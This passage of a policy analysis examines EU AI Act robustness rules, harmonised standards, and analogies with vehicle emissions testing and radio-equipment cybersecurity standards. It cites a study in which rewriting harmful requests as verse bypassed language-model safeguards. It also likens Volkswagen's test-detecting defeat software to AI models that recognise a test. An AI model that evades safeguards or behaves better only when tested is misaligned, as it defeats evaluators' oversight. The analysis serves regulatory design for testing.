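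The two laws also define cybersecurity differently. The Cybersecurity Act includes both accidental and deliberate threats, while the AI Act deals with accidental ones under robustness. Nolte and colleagues expect this to cause confusion. For example, a provider might argue that a certificate covering accidental failures should also count towards robustness. That argument looks weak because Article 42(2) mentions only cybersecurity.

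### General-purpose models have duties but no certificate

The models in the poetry study come under the Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models. Article 55, the demanding part of that chapter, applies only to models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if the computation used to train it exceeded 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

Providers of these models must evaluate them, carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues found no robustness duty for them comparable to Article 15(4). No rule in this chapter clearly applies if a model gets worse when users write in an unusual style, without an attack. The provider of the ranking program must still make its whole system robust, even though the company that supplied the model did not have to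 make the model robust.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, gives the details. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and, in most cases, work by independent outside evaluators. Safeguards must withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking. The Code sets no maximum attack success rate, and signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk.

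Harmonised standards could eventually cover general-purpose models too, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but following it gives no presumption of conformity. These models also don't undergo conformity assessment in the strict sense, because providers don't have to certify them or put a CE marking on them before sale. The Commission supervises providers directly.

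No cited standard for high-risk systems contains a robustness test, static or otherwise. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act and the Code call for adversarial testing, which a fixed set of plain requests would not satisfy. Both facts undermine Bisconti and colleagues' assumption that regulators rely on static benchmarks. Their recommendation to vary the style of requests in conformity assessment still makes sense, but it belongs in the standards for high-risk systems.

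When the study first came out, the researchers made a stronger claim. According to *AI models’ safety features can be circumvented with poetry, research finds* (Bertuzzi, 2025), they believed that leading companies' safety features fell short of both the Act's rules for general-purpose models and the Code. The results don't establish this. They show that safeguards can be bypassed, but the legal duties concern systemic risk, which the study did not measure. Some of the 25 models may also fall below the threshold for Article 55.

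Of the nine developers in the study, only OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and Google had signed the Code's safety commitments. The other four, including DeepSeek, whose models did badly on prompts written in verse, could not have broken those commitments.

The study makes it easier to argue that a signatory is in breach if it tests its safeguards only on plain requests, because the signatory would now struggle to call that evaluation state of the art.

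The Commission did not immediately respond when Bertuzzi asked for comment on 20 November 2025, the day the study appeared. Its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began only in August 2026. In November 2026 it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Such supervision can respond to new attacks faster than a standard can, but it leaves the companies' customers without a certificate to rely on.

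### One standard cited and the rest unfinished

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, due by April 2025. They missed both that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. The revised request covers the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 10 to 15, as well as quality management and conformity assessment.

The first citation came in October 2026. It was for EN 18286, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October. The standards that matter most here stood as follows in autumn 2026:

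| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft |
| prEN 18229 | Accuracy and robustness | Draft, with its parts being rearranged during 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft |

EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work. A provider that follows it can be presumed to have a proper quality management system, which should make careful testing more likely, but the standard gives no presumption that the provider's AI system is robust.

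The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, would meet the Act's rule on quality management. It decided that the standard would not, because the standard's idea of risk and overall aim were too different from the Act's. The Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas ISO's management standards start from the organisation's own objectives.

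Outsiders know little about the tests in the remaining drafts. The trade union confederation ETUC covers the drafting committee in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), which says that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards bodies for details. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts for the Commission and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

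The checklist those officials used is more informative, and the Commission will use it again for the final review. It requires a standard to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests to be reproducible and appropriate so that anyone can verify the result objectively. Requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

These criteria are sensible for most products, but a fixed list of prompts meets them much more easily than adaptive testing does. Two laboratories that put the same 1,200 requests to the same model should get similar scores. If each laboratory instead asks its best people to break the model, the results will depend on who those people are and how long they have. A drafter who wanted adaptive testing would therefore have to specify the attacker's budget, tools and stopping rule closely enough for another laboratory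 to repeat the test. This is possible in principle, and security certification deals with a similar problem by rating the effort an attack needs.

The rush to finish may also make weak tests harder to correct. A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments and vote on the draft. The committee deals with the comments, and the national bodies then vote again on the final text. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures for the delayed AI standards. A draft that wins the enquiry vote can now go to publication without the second vote, and the committee can defer comments to the next edition.

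Suppose a university laboratory comments that a draft standard tests robustness only with plain prose. The national bodies approve the draft anyway, and the committee leaves the comment for the next edition, which has no promised date. If the Commission then cites the standard without a restriction, the presumption of conformity applies despite the known gap in the test.

One reasonable argument for the fast track is that, without standards, providers of high-risk systems would have to work out for themselves what Article 15 requires, which would be hardest for small companies. A deferred comment also gives the Commission a reason to look closely at the standard before citing it. The Commission can respond to a weak test by refusing or restricting the citation, but not by writing a better test into the standard. It says it has no power to interfere in the technical content as long as the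 standard matches the law and the procedure was correct.

### The dispute over who drafts the tests

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the committee making the AI standards. It wanted the committee's minutes, its working documents, the affiliations of its experts and the clients of any consultants among them made public.

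The group relied on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor how they are made. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to such standards. The group argued that if standards are law, the public should be able to see who writes them and how.

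The European Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. In the Commission's view, the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts and minutes because they have no legal effect before then, and publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The argument is legally respectable, but it allows access at the wrong stage for testing. Outsiders who could point out a missing attack can't easily see the draft while it is still easy to change, and attackers can read the finished test.

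The committee's makeup is also unclear. A survey that its inclusiveness group launched in March 2025 found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the members. The Commission cites this figure but holds no official statistics. The survey doesn't refute the complaint, because the "independent" category could include consultants who work for technology companies, and a headcount doesn't show who does most of the drafting.

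The Commission defends a large role for industry, arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of standards. Both points are true, and people who build AI systems often know best how they fail. But they also have an interest in tests that their employers' products will pass. The poetry study has a possible conflict of interest too. It came from a joint project of Sapienza University of Rome and DEXAI, an AI safety evaluation company that could gain business if the law required more testing.

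Some other groups do have influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer association ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps fund both, but such organisations still report that the length and cost of standards work make it hard to take part.

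The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and concluded that the substance of standards is meaningfully reviewed before the Commission approves them. It also encouraged the Commission to press the standards organisations for more openness and made several suggestions.

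Two days later the European Ombudsman publicised that request in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The suggestions are not binding, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that set their own confidentiality rules.

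## Vehicle emissions: from a fixed laboratory cycle to tests on the road

The EU regulates cars through a separate regime called type approval, so they do not carry the CE marking. Before a new model can go on sale, a national authority must certify that a prototype meets more than 70 safety, environmental and production requirements, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019). Laboratories known as technical services do the testing, sometimes on the manufacturer's own premises. The law sets the test and the limits, and there is no internal control.

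An authority had to approve every model against a limit in milligrams, yet for years the results were a poor guide to pollution on the road. The main fault was in the design of the test, which is why the case matters for AI standards. The examiners also had faults, and a European Parliament inquiry found that manufacturers could choose their technical service, that testing fees were a significant source of revenue, and that manufacturers could rehearse the test many times before the official run. But a stricter laboratory running the same test would have got much the same numbers.

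### The same twenty minutes every time

From 1990, laboratories used the New European Driving Cycle to test vehicle emissions. The car stood on rollers while a driver followed a fixed speed profile for 20 minutes. The profile covered 11 km at an average of 34 km/h and never went above 120 km/h. The rules also fixed the temperature and humidity.

Regulators had good reasons to keep the test conditions narrow. As Franco, Posada Sánchez and colleagues (2014) point out in *Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars*, this makes results comparable and holds every car to the same standard. The Commission's reviewers want much the same from tests in the AI standards. But the engineers who designed the cars also knew the test's speed profile.

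Some manufacturers prepared the test car with favourable tyres, adjusted brakes or a disconnected alternator. Between 2001 and 2016 the official carbon dioxide figures for new cars fell by almost 31%, while emissions on the road fell by 9%, according to one estimate cited by the auditors.

For diesel engines the larger problem was nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage health. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine lowers NOx but produces more soot, which builds up in the particulate filter. Other control systems use extra fuel or a urea solution. A manufacturer could largely avoid these drawbacks by running the controls at full strength only in conditions that the test covered.

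### How large the gap was

Between the Euro 3 and Euro 5 standards, the EU cut the NOx limit for diesel cars from 500 to 180 milligrams per kilometre (mg/km), but emissions on the road barely changed. Transport & Environment (2018), a campaign group, analysed more than 700,000 readings taken between 2011 and 2017 by instruments that measure the exhaust of passing cars. Diesels built to the Euro 2 to Euro 5 standards averaged 1,000 to 1,150 mg/km. Euro 6 diesels averaged about 450 mg/km, against a limit of 80.

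Portable equipment measures individual cars in more detail. Franco and colleagues, at the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), combined data from 97 trips totaling 6,400 km by 15 diesels in Europe and the United States. On average, the cars emitted 7.1 times the Euro 6 limit for NOx. Much of the NOx came in spikes lasting a few seconds, mostly during ordinary driving, such as pulling away from a standstill or climbing a hill.

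Fifteen cars are a small sample, and larger samples gave lower averages. Across 541 diesels, ICCT found that Euro 5 cars averaged 4.1 times the limit and Euro 6 cars 4.5 times. Imperial College London's *Cars under new EU rules produce 4.5x more pollution on average* also reports an average of 4.5 times the limit for 39 Euro 6 diesels.

For certification, the spread between cars matters more than the average. On the road, the cleanest of the 15 cars roughly met the limit, and the dirtiest emitted 25 times the limit. So the technology to comply existed, but the laboratory test gave manufacturers little reason to use it and didn't show buyers which cars had it. The same problem arises with Qwen3 Max and Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored similarly on plain requests but very differently on requests written in verse.

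### Software that could rule out a test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of violating emissions standards. The company then admitted that 11 million diesel vehicles worldwide contained a defeat device, which makes emission controls less effective in conditions drivers can expect in normal use.

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues used engine code and leaked documentation to work out how the software operated. When the engine started, the software selected its clean settings if temperatures and air pressure were within very wide bounds. It then compared the distance driven with the time elapsed. Its most developed version stored seven pairs of curves, several of which closely matched official test cycles. Once the car's distance over time had fallen outside all seven pairs, which ruled out any known test, the software switched to more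 polluting settings.

The software treated every trip as a test by default, because treating a test as ordinary driving could have lost the manufacturer its approval, while the opposite mistake meant only a few kilometres of cleaner driving.

A car could also evade the test with a much cruder method, a timer. Contag and colleagues found one in a Fiat 500X that made the car clean out its NOx trap less often from 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, when the 20-minute European laboratory test would have ended. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test. Strictly speaking, the timer was consistent with that denial, because it only tracked the time since the engine started.

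The researchers also searched 926 versions of engine software and found a potential defeat device in 406. The affected versions span eight years, which shows how long such code can go undetected in official testing. These figures do not estimate the share of cars affected, because many of the files came from Volkswagen's own repair portal. An examiner who measures only the exhaust, under published conditions, has almost no chance of finding such code, and the same difficulty arises with AI models that recognise a test.

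### How the on-road test works

The Commission's Joint Research Centre reported the gap in 2011, four years before the scandal. In October 2012, a working group decided to develop a test on public roads, called the Real Driving Emissions test, which became binding for new models in September 2017. It supplements a new laboratory test that is longer and more dynamic than the one it replaced.

The on-road test has five steps:

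1. Technicians connect portable gas analysers to the exhaust pipe and a reader to the car's diagnostic system.
2. A driver takes the car through town, along rural roads and onto a motorway, in ordinary traffic.
3. The tester checks that the trip was valid. Temperature, altitude, speeds and distances must fall within set ranges, and the driving must be neither too aggressive nor too gentle.
4. The tester divides the mass of NOx by the distance. If the car produced far more carbon dioxide per kilometre than in the laboratory, a correction lowers the result.
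5. The result must be below the limit for the whole trip and also for the urban part alone.

The auditors listed these ranges, among others, in February 2019:

| Condition | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Duration | 90 to 120 minutes |
| Urban share of distance | 29% to 44% |
| Average urban speed | 15 to 40 km/h |
| Top speed | 145 km/h, or 160 km/h for 3% of motorway driving |
| Temperature, normal | 0 to 30 °C |
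| Temperature, extended | −7 to 0 °C and 30 to 35 °C |
| Altitude, normal | Up to 700 m |
| Altitude, extended | 700 to 1,300 m |

Traffic, weather and the choice of route make each road test different, even though nobody selects the conditions at random. The manufacturer knows the ranges of test conditions in advance but not the exact speeds, so a stored speed profile is useless. The surest way to pass is to keep emissions low throughout those ranges.

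The limit on the road is higher than in the laboratory. DieselNet's *EU*, a technical guide to the test, gives the formula:

road limit = conformity factor × laboratory limit

The NOx conformity factor was 2.1 at first, then 1.43, and it is 1.10 under the later Euro 6e stage. With a laboratory limit of 80 mg/km, diesels may therefore emit 168, 114.4 and 88 mg/km respectively.

Suppose a diesel car has a conformity factor of 1.43, which gives it a NOx limit of 114.4 mg/km. On a mild day it drives 80 km, including 27 km in town, and emits 7.6 grams of NOx, including 3.24 grams in town (the trip figures are invented). It averages 7,600 / 80 = 95 mg/km over the whole trip, which is below the limit, but 3,240 / 27 = 120 mg/km in town, so it fails. Without the separate urban limit, the car would pass because its lower emissions on the open road would offset its higher emissions in town, where most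 people breathe the pollution.

Now suppose the car emits the same amounts at −3 °C. In extended conditions the tester divides the measured emissions by 1.6, so the urban figure becomes 75 mg/km and the car passes. The effective limit in these conditions is 1.6 × 114.4 = 183 mg/km, more than twice the laboratory limit.

### The fight over the conformity factor

Officially, the factor exists because portable equipment measures less accurately than a laboratory. That justifies some allowance but does not explain a factor of 2.1. The Commission first proposed a temporary limit of 128 mg/km, a factor of 1.6, and the limit rose to 168 mg/km during the legislative process. Even the later margin of 43% looks generous, because the Joint Research Centre put the necessary margin for NOx at 32% in 2020 and 23% in 2021.

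Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors in court. In December 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission could not use its implementing powers to introduce them. It did not decide whether they were technically necessary. The Commission then asked the legislature to reinstate them. The European Parliament wanted them gone by the end of September 2022, and by April 2021 it and the Council had not agreed.

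In January 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union set the ruling aside on procedural grounds, because the regulation did not directly concern the cities (*Press Release No 2/22*, 2022). In August 2022 Euro 6e reduced the NOx factor to 1.10 and described the extra 10% as an error margin.

### A duty that goes beyond the test

Volkswagen's software was illegal even though the cars passed the laboratory test. Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 715/2007* (2007) requires cars to comply "in normal use" and bans defeat devices, with a few exceptions. Manufacturers relied heavily on one exception, which allows a device needed to protect the engine from damage or accident.

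In *IR v Volkswagen AG* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union read the exception narrowly. The case concerned software that kept exhaust-gas recirculation fully effective only between 15 and 33 °C and below 1,000 metres. Volkswagen had included it in the update that was supposed to remove the original defeat device. The court held that the new software was a defeat device too, because those limits exclude much ordinary European driving. The exception covers only immediate risks to the engine that are serious enough to create a specific hazard while driving, and never covers a device that would have to operate for most of the year.

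This reading could affect many cars. In ICCT's *Reassessment of Excess NOx from European Diesel Cars*, about 42% of 1,400 official tests in controlled settings exceeded an "extreme" threshold, usually three or four times the limit. ICCT considers a prohibited device almost certain above that level. That seems a little too confident for a single car, since a broken part can also raise emissions. But broken parts are unlikely to explain so many results.

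Private parties can also act on such findings. The court ruled in March 2023 that buyers can claim compensation from the manufacturer if an unlawful device has caused them damage, according to Agence Europe's *EU law protects special interests of purchaser of a motor vehicle*. In *Case C-873/19 Deutsche Umwelthilfe eV v Bundesrepublik Deutschland*, it held that an environmental group must be able to challenge a type approval before the national courts.

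### Checks on cars in use, and Euro 7

At first, the on-road test applied only to new models at approval. The EU extended it to cars already in use to keep emissions limited "during the normal life of the vehicles" (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018). Authorities must now run on-road tests on models they have approved, covering cars up to five years old or driven up to 100,000 km.

Few tests are required or planned. The Commission expected authorities in France, Spain and Luxembourg to check around five models a year each, using three to ten cars per model. Separate market surveillance rules require one test for every 40,000 new registrations, and only a fifth of those tests must measure exhaust. For the Netherlands, the auditors calculated a minimum of three cars a year. The Joint Research Centre planned to test another 40 to 50 models a year. Recognised outside groups may also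 test cars, but the portable equipment alone costs about €80,000.

Euro 7, the next set of limits, was established by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024). It has applied to new models since 29 November 2026 and will apply to all new cars a year later, with a later date for small manufacturers. Euronews' *New cars to comply with European law regulating tyres and brakes* (2026) reports that Euro 7 also covers brakes, tyres and battery wear. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1706* (2025), the manufacturer must ensure that on-road results stay within the limits throughout a legally defined lifetime.

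The same regulation sets up screening tests for "manipulation devices", the new term for software like Volkswagen's. Surveillance authorities should use varied tests and look for undocumented changes in behaviour when the car detects test conditions. They compare the results with special thresholds instead of the emission limits. This is sensible because a car could stay within the limit on a given day and still contain the software.

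### What improved and what remains outside the test

By November 2018, 463 diesel versions on sale in Germany had met the first binding on-road limit of 168 mg/km. The auditors compare this with averages of around 800 mg/km for Euro 5 diesels and 450 mg/km for earlier Euro 6 diesels, which suggests a fall of at least 63% from the earlier Euro 6 level. The comparison overstates the improvement somewhat, because 168 mg/km is a maximum for the trips the test permits, while the earlier figures are averages over a wider range of driving. Still, the fall is much larger than any that tighter laboratory limits achieved between Euro 2 and Euro 5. Manufacturers achieved it mainly by fitting more effective exhaust treatment.

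Repairs to older cars reduced emissions less. Automobile clubs tested nine recalled vehicles on a motorway cycle in the laboratory and found that emissions had fallen by 25% on average but were still around 590 mg/km.

The test still excludes some driving, including trips below −7 °C, at high altitude or with very aggressive acceleration. The auditors warn that manufacturers may optimise cars for the permitted ranges and leave emissions high outside them. Examiners can still test cars under those excluded conditions. For *On road vehicle emissions beyond RDE conditions* (2019), the Joint Research Centre drove 21 cars outside the permitted ranges, although only three of the ten diesels had been certified under the first binding on-road standard.

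Manufacturers also found a new way to benefit from the replacement laboratory test, by overstating emissions. For 114 vehicles, the carbon dioxide values they declared were on average about 4.5% higher than the measured ones. The EU planned to set later targets as percentage cuts from a 2021 starting point, so a higher starting point would make the targets easier to meet. The Commission responded by proposing to calculate the starting point from measured values.

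### What a robustness test could borrow

The most useful idea for AI is to declare a range of conditions and test at unpredictable points within it. For the program that ranks job applications, a standard could publish the range, such as letters of one to three pages, from chatty to legalistic, by native and non-native writers. The laboratory would then write new letters within that range for each assessment. The provider would know what to prepare for without seeing the letters in advance, and other laboratories could repeat the procedure with different letters. This method suits the non-malicious variation that Article 15(4) of the AI Act covers.

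The urban limit is also worth copying, because a program that handles most letters well but fails on those by non-native writers should not pass on its overall average.

The conformity factor is a warning for AI safety standards. The models that judge answers in safety tests make mistakes, so a standard might reasonably allow for them. But its drafters should have to measure the judge's error rate first, because an allowance larger than the error would lower the pass mark.

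The analogy fails when someone is attacking the system. In the emissions case, manufacturers adapted to the test, and unpredictable trips are a good way to counter that. But nobody sets road conditions such as temperature to make a particular car pollute as much as possible. An attacker searches for the system's weak point, and tests drawn at random from the range of conditions could easily miss it.

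A range is also harder to define for writing styles than for temperatures. A car with low emissions at 5 °C and at 15 °C will usually have low emissions at 10 °C, unless its software changes how the emission controls work. Plain prose, legal prose and verse don't lie on a comparable scale, so good results on two of them are much weaker evidence that the third will also be good.

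## Radio equipment: a standard that gives only part of the presumption

EU law sets the emissions test for cars directly, so legislators could replace it when it failed. For routers, baby monitors and other connected radio products, outside committees write the tests and the Commission decides how much legal effect they have. In January 2025 it cited three cybersecurity standards for these products but withheld the presumption of conformity from parts of them. It could also withhold the presumption from a weak robustness test in an AI standard.

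### Rules that waited for their standards

The Radio Equipment Directive of 2014 contains three cybersecurity requirements, on harm to networks, on personal data and privacy, and on fraud. They apply only to the kinds of product that the Commission specifies. According to the Council of the EU, the Commission specified these in October 2021 and set a starting date of 1 August 2024.

In August 2022 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards by 30 September 2023. Nobody had written harmonised standards on these subjects before, and the two organisations asked for at least nine more months. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2444* (2023) then moved the starting date to 1 August 2025, on the grounds that complying without standards, although legal, would be "very cumbersome". Lawmakers gave a similar reason when they postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules three years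 later.

The resulting standard, EN 18031, has one part for each requirement. Part 1 covers products that connect to the internet. Part 2 covers products that process personal data, with special clauses for toys and childcare products. Part 3 covers products that handle money or virtual currency.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026) repeals the radio rules from 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act, a broader law on products with digital elements, applies in full. Authorities can still enforce the radio rules after that date against products sold while the rules applied.

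### What the Commission held back

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) cites all three parts of EN 18031, with four restrictions. The European Commission's *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024* adds which of them bring in a notified body:

| Restricted text | Parts | The Commission's reason | Can the manufacturer still assess itself? |
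|---|---|---|---|
| Sections headed "rationale" and "guidance" | 1, 2, 3 | They contain explanations and examples, not specifications | Yes |
| Clauses 6.2.5.1 and 6.2.5.2, on default passwords | 1, 2, 3 | They let a manufacturer allow users to go without a password | Yes, if the product doesn't allow this |
| Clauses 6.1.3 to 6.1.6, on access control for toys and childcare products | 2 | Some of the permitted methods may be incompatible with control by a parent | Yes, if a parent or guardian can control access |
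| Clause 6.3.2.4, on secure updates | 3 | None of the permitted methods is enough alone to protect financial assets | No |

The first restriction is routine. The other three concern clauses that let manufacturers choose between methods, at least one of which the Commission considered too weak.

For passwords and parental control, the standard offers both acceptable and unacceptable options, so the Commission could exclude just the unacceptable ones. A manufacturer that uses none of the excluded options keeps the full presumption.

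The standard's provisions on updates were harder to fix. Clause 6.3.2.4 accepts digital signatures, secure communication, access control or some other method, and the Commission found each of them insufficient alone. The clause apparently gives no criterion for a sufficient combination, so the Commission had nothing adequate to cite and withheld the presumption whatever the product's design. A company that makes payment terminals might sensibly combine signatures with a secure connection, but it would still need a notified body, which seems harsh on a careful manufacturer.

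Deleting text can therefore repair a standard that permits too much, but it cannot supply a test that the standard lacks.

### A weather station with no password

Suppose a company makes a weather station that connects to the internet and handles no personal data, so that only Part 1 applies. Whether the company needs a notified body depends on a small design decision:

- If the owner has to choose a password before the station will work, and the company follows the rest of Part 1, the station gets the presumption. The company can use internal control.
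- If the setup screen has a "Skip" button, the station still complies with the standard as written. But it loses the presumption, and the company must go to a notified body. It makes no difference if nearly all owners choose a password, because the restriction applies as soon as the product lets them go without one.
- If the company ignores EN 18031 and follows its own specification, it needs a notified body even if its passwords are excellent.

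The restriction doesn't ban the "Skip" button. A notified body judges the station against the directive's requirement itself, so the company could try to persuade the body that other protections make a password unnecessary. For example, the station might accept new settings only while somebody holds down a button on the case.

Most companies would presumably delete the "Skip" button instead, since that costs almost nothing and avoids an outside examination. When the Commission issued its guidance, only 24 notified bodies were competent to do these examinations. So the restriction can change how manufacturers design products even though the Commission wrote no requirement of its own.

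### Refusing, restricting and withdrawing a citation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) gives the Commission its powers. Under Article 10, the Commission works with the standards organisations to check whether a finished standard matches the original request. The Commission must cite the standard "without delay" if it satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, and can refuse to cite it otherwise.

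Restrictions appear in Article 11, which deals with formal objections by a member state or the European Parliament, but not in Article 10. The Commission nevertheless relied on Article 10 for its decision on EN 18031, and that decision mentions no formal objection. In practice, then, the Commission can restrict a standard without a formal objection.

A member state or the Parliament that formally objects to a standard has to explain in detail where it falls short. The Commission then consults a committee or other experts. If the standard has no citation yet, the Commission can grant one, grant one with restrictions or refuse. If the standard already has a citation, the Commission can maintain, restrict or withdraw it. The Commission must publish information about its decision and can request a revision of the standard.

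Before a standard is cited, a committee of member state representatives only advises the Commission, but once it is cited, the same kind of committee can block the Commission's decision. A poor test is therefore easier to stop before citation than after, which is unfortunate for AI because people often discover that a test is poor only when new attacks appear.

Even quite basic standards can draw objections. RAJ Devices' *European Commission formally objects to device and IVD standards* reports that the Commission itself objected to 11 standards for medical and diagnostic devices, including the one on risk management. It wanted either the standards to be changed or companies to stop referring to them in their technical documentation.

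### Why a cracked building matters

In 2005 James Elliott Construction put up a building in Ireland, and it cracked because the material under its floors was so poor. Repairs cost €1.6 million, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-613/14, James Elliott Construction*. The builder sued Irish Asphalt, which had quarried and supplied the material. Part of the dispute was over which test method could show that the material had breached a harmonised standard, and at what date.

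The Irish Supreme Court's referral to the Court of Justice of the EU raised the question of whether EU judges could interpret a document written by a private standards body. In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court held that they could, because a cited harmonised standard forms part of EU law.

Before the *James Elliott* ruling, many lawyers assumed that voluntary technical standards were not law. Van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin (2017), in *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction*, write of a "serious crisis of faith" and expect the court to take a more active role in judging whether standards are lawful. In July 2017 the European Parliament called for more control and accountability. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, also thinks the ruling could lead to closer involvement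 by the courts.

The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) reads the case much more narrowly, arguing that "part of Union law" refers only to the court's power to answer questions from national courts and does not change the status of standards in general. The court's 2024 ruling on public access to standards makes this argument harder to defend, because the judges relied on the same idea in a case that no national court had referred.

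Even on the narrow reading, the Commission has good reason to examine standards closely before citing them, because judges may later have to interpret every clause. A vague phrase such as "suitable robustness tests" would leave a court to decide which attacks a provider should have tried.

### Delay, uncertainty and the reply

The Commission cited EN 18031 about two and a half years after requesting it. This was faster than the six-year average, but 16 months after the original deadline and only six months before the rules began to apply. Until then, a company making payment terminals could not be sure that it would need a notified body. Van Bocxlaer (2025) wrote in *New Cybersecurity Rules for Radio Equipment* that the industry "finally" had "planning security".

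Software companies have wider complaints. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, Adach (2026) lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards and poor adaptation to fast-moving technologies, especially software. The highlights of a hearing at the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2026) note that lawmakers can make a normally voluntary standard compulsory by referring to it directly in a law, so the uncertainty is understandable.

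The Commission accepts much of the complaint about speed. It counts slow standard-setting among the "Terrible Ten" barriers to the single market, according to KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults with a view to revising its standardisation regulation* (2025) attributes the delay to the bodies that write the standards. The dates for EN 18031 largely fit this view, because CEN and CENELEC asked for at least nine of the 16 extra months.

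In CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, the consumer association ANEC agrees that standards should arrive on time but worries more that faster procedures could weaken inclusiveness or transparency. It wants the Commission to keep final responsibility for checking that standards comply with the law, and to replace the outside consultants who now assess them with a permanent, multidisciplinary team of its own.

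ANEC has the better argument on EN 18031, since a Commission that cited whatever standards it received would have given the presumption to products without passwords. But the industry has a point about timing, because anyone who knew the subject could find these faults by reading the clauses, so a permanent team could have raised them while the committee was still drafting. The committee might have kept the options anyway, but manufacturers would have had a warning.

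According to Adach, the October 2026 reform proposal includes a Chief Standardisation Officer and a Centre of Excellence on European Standardisation. The Brussels Times reports that the proposal would also allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the European system, under defined conditions. An industry consortium's benchmark might then enter an AI standard more easily, which would make early checking more important.

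### The first Cyber Resilience Act standard

The European Commission is also using standards to support the Cyber Resilience Act, on a larger scale. It requested them in February 2025, and the first, EN 40000-1-2, came out on 18 November 2026, according to its *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. EN 40000-1-2 sets out principles for managing cybersecurity from design to the end of support, for products as different as smart locks and browsers. More than 30 other standards are in preparation.

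The Commission does not appear to have cited EN 40000-1-2. The announcement does not mention a citation, and IBF Solutions' *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act*, a consultancy's review last updated two days before publication, found no plans for one. The presumption under the European Union's *Article 27 Presumption of conformity* (2024) depends on citation, as it does in the AI Act, so following the standard does not yet create a presumption.

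This seems deliberate. Under EN 40000-1-2, manufacturers assess their risks and choose suitable measures, but the standard leaves the measures to other standards. In its request, the European Commission planned the general standards as a framework for more specific ones. IBF Solutions expects citations for the product-specific standards and for a general one on handling vulnerabilities.

Poireault (2026), in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*, reports that in August ETSI began the approval process for 17 draft product-specific standards, which cover products such as password managers, routers and operating systems. On 10 November the Commission extended the deadlines for all the product-specific standards by three months in total.

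### A restriction for a robustness clause

Imagine that the AI robustness standard has a clause 9.4 with two options. A provider can either (a) reach a set score on a public benchmark or (b) pass a held-out test, whose items it has not seen before fixing the system for assessment. The Commission could strike out the weaker option, as it did with passwords:

> This harmonised standard does not confer a presumption of conformity with Article 15(4) or (5) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 if the provider relies on option (a) alone when applying clause 9.4.

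The draft covers both paragraphs of Article 15 of the AI Act because a restyled request can be an innocent variation or an attack. Because of the word "alone", the provider can still use the benchmark for early checks. Option (b) would need its own scrutiny because a hidden set of requests in plain prose would miss the same failures as a public one.

If clause 9.4 contained only the benchmark, there would be no better option to fall back on. The Commission would then need an unconditional restriction, like the one on updates:

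> As regards clause 9.4, this harmonised standard does not confer a presumption of conformity with Article 15(4) or (5) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

A compromise that denied the presumption to any provider using "only public test items" would leave a loophole, because a provider could avoid the restriction by adding a single private prompt. To close it, the Commission would have to specify how many unseen items the test needs and how varied they must be. It would then be writing the test itself, which it says it has no power to do.

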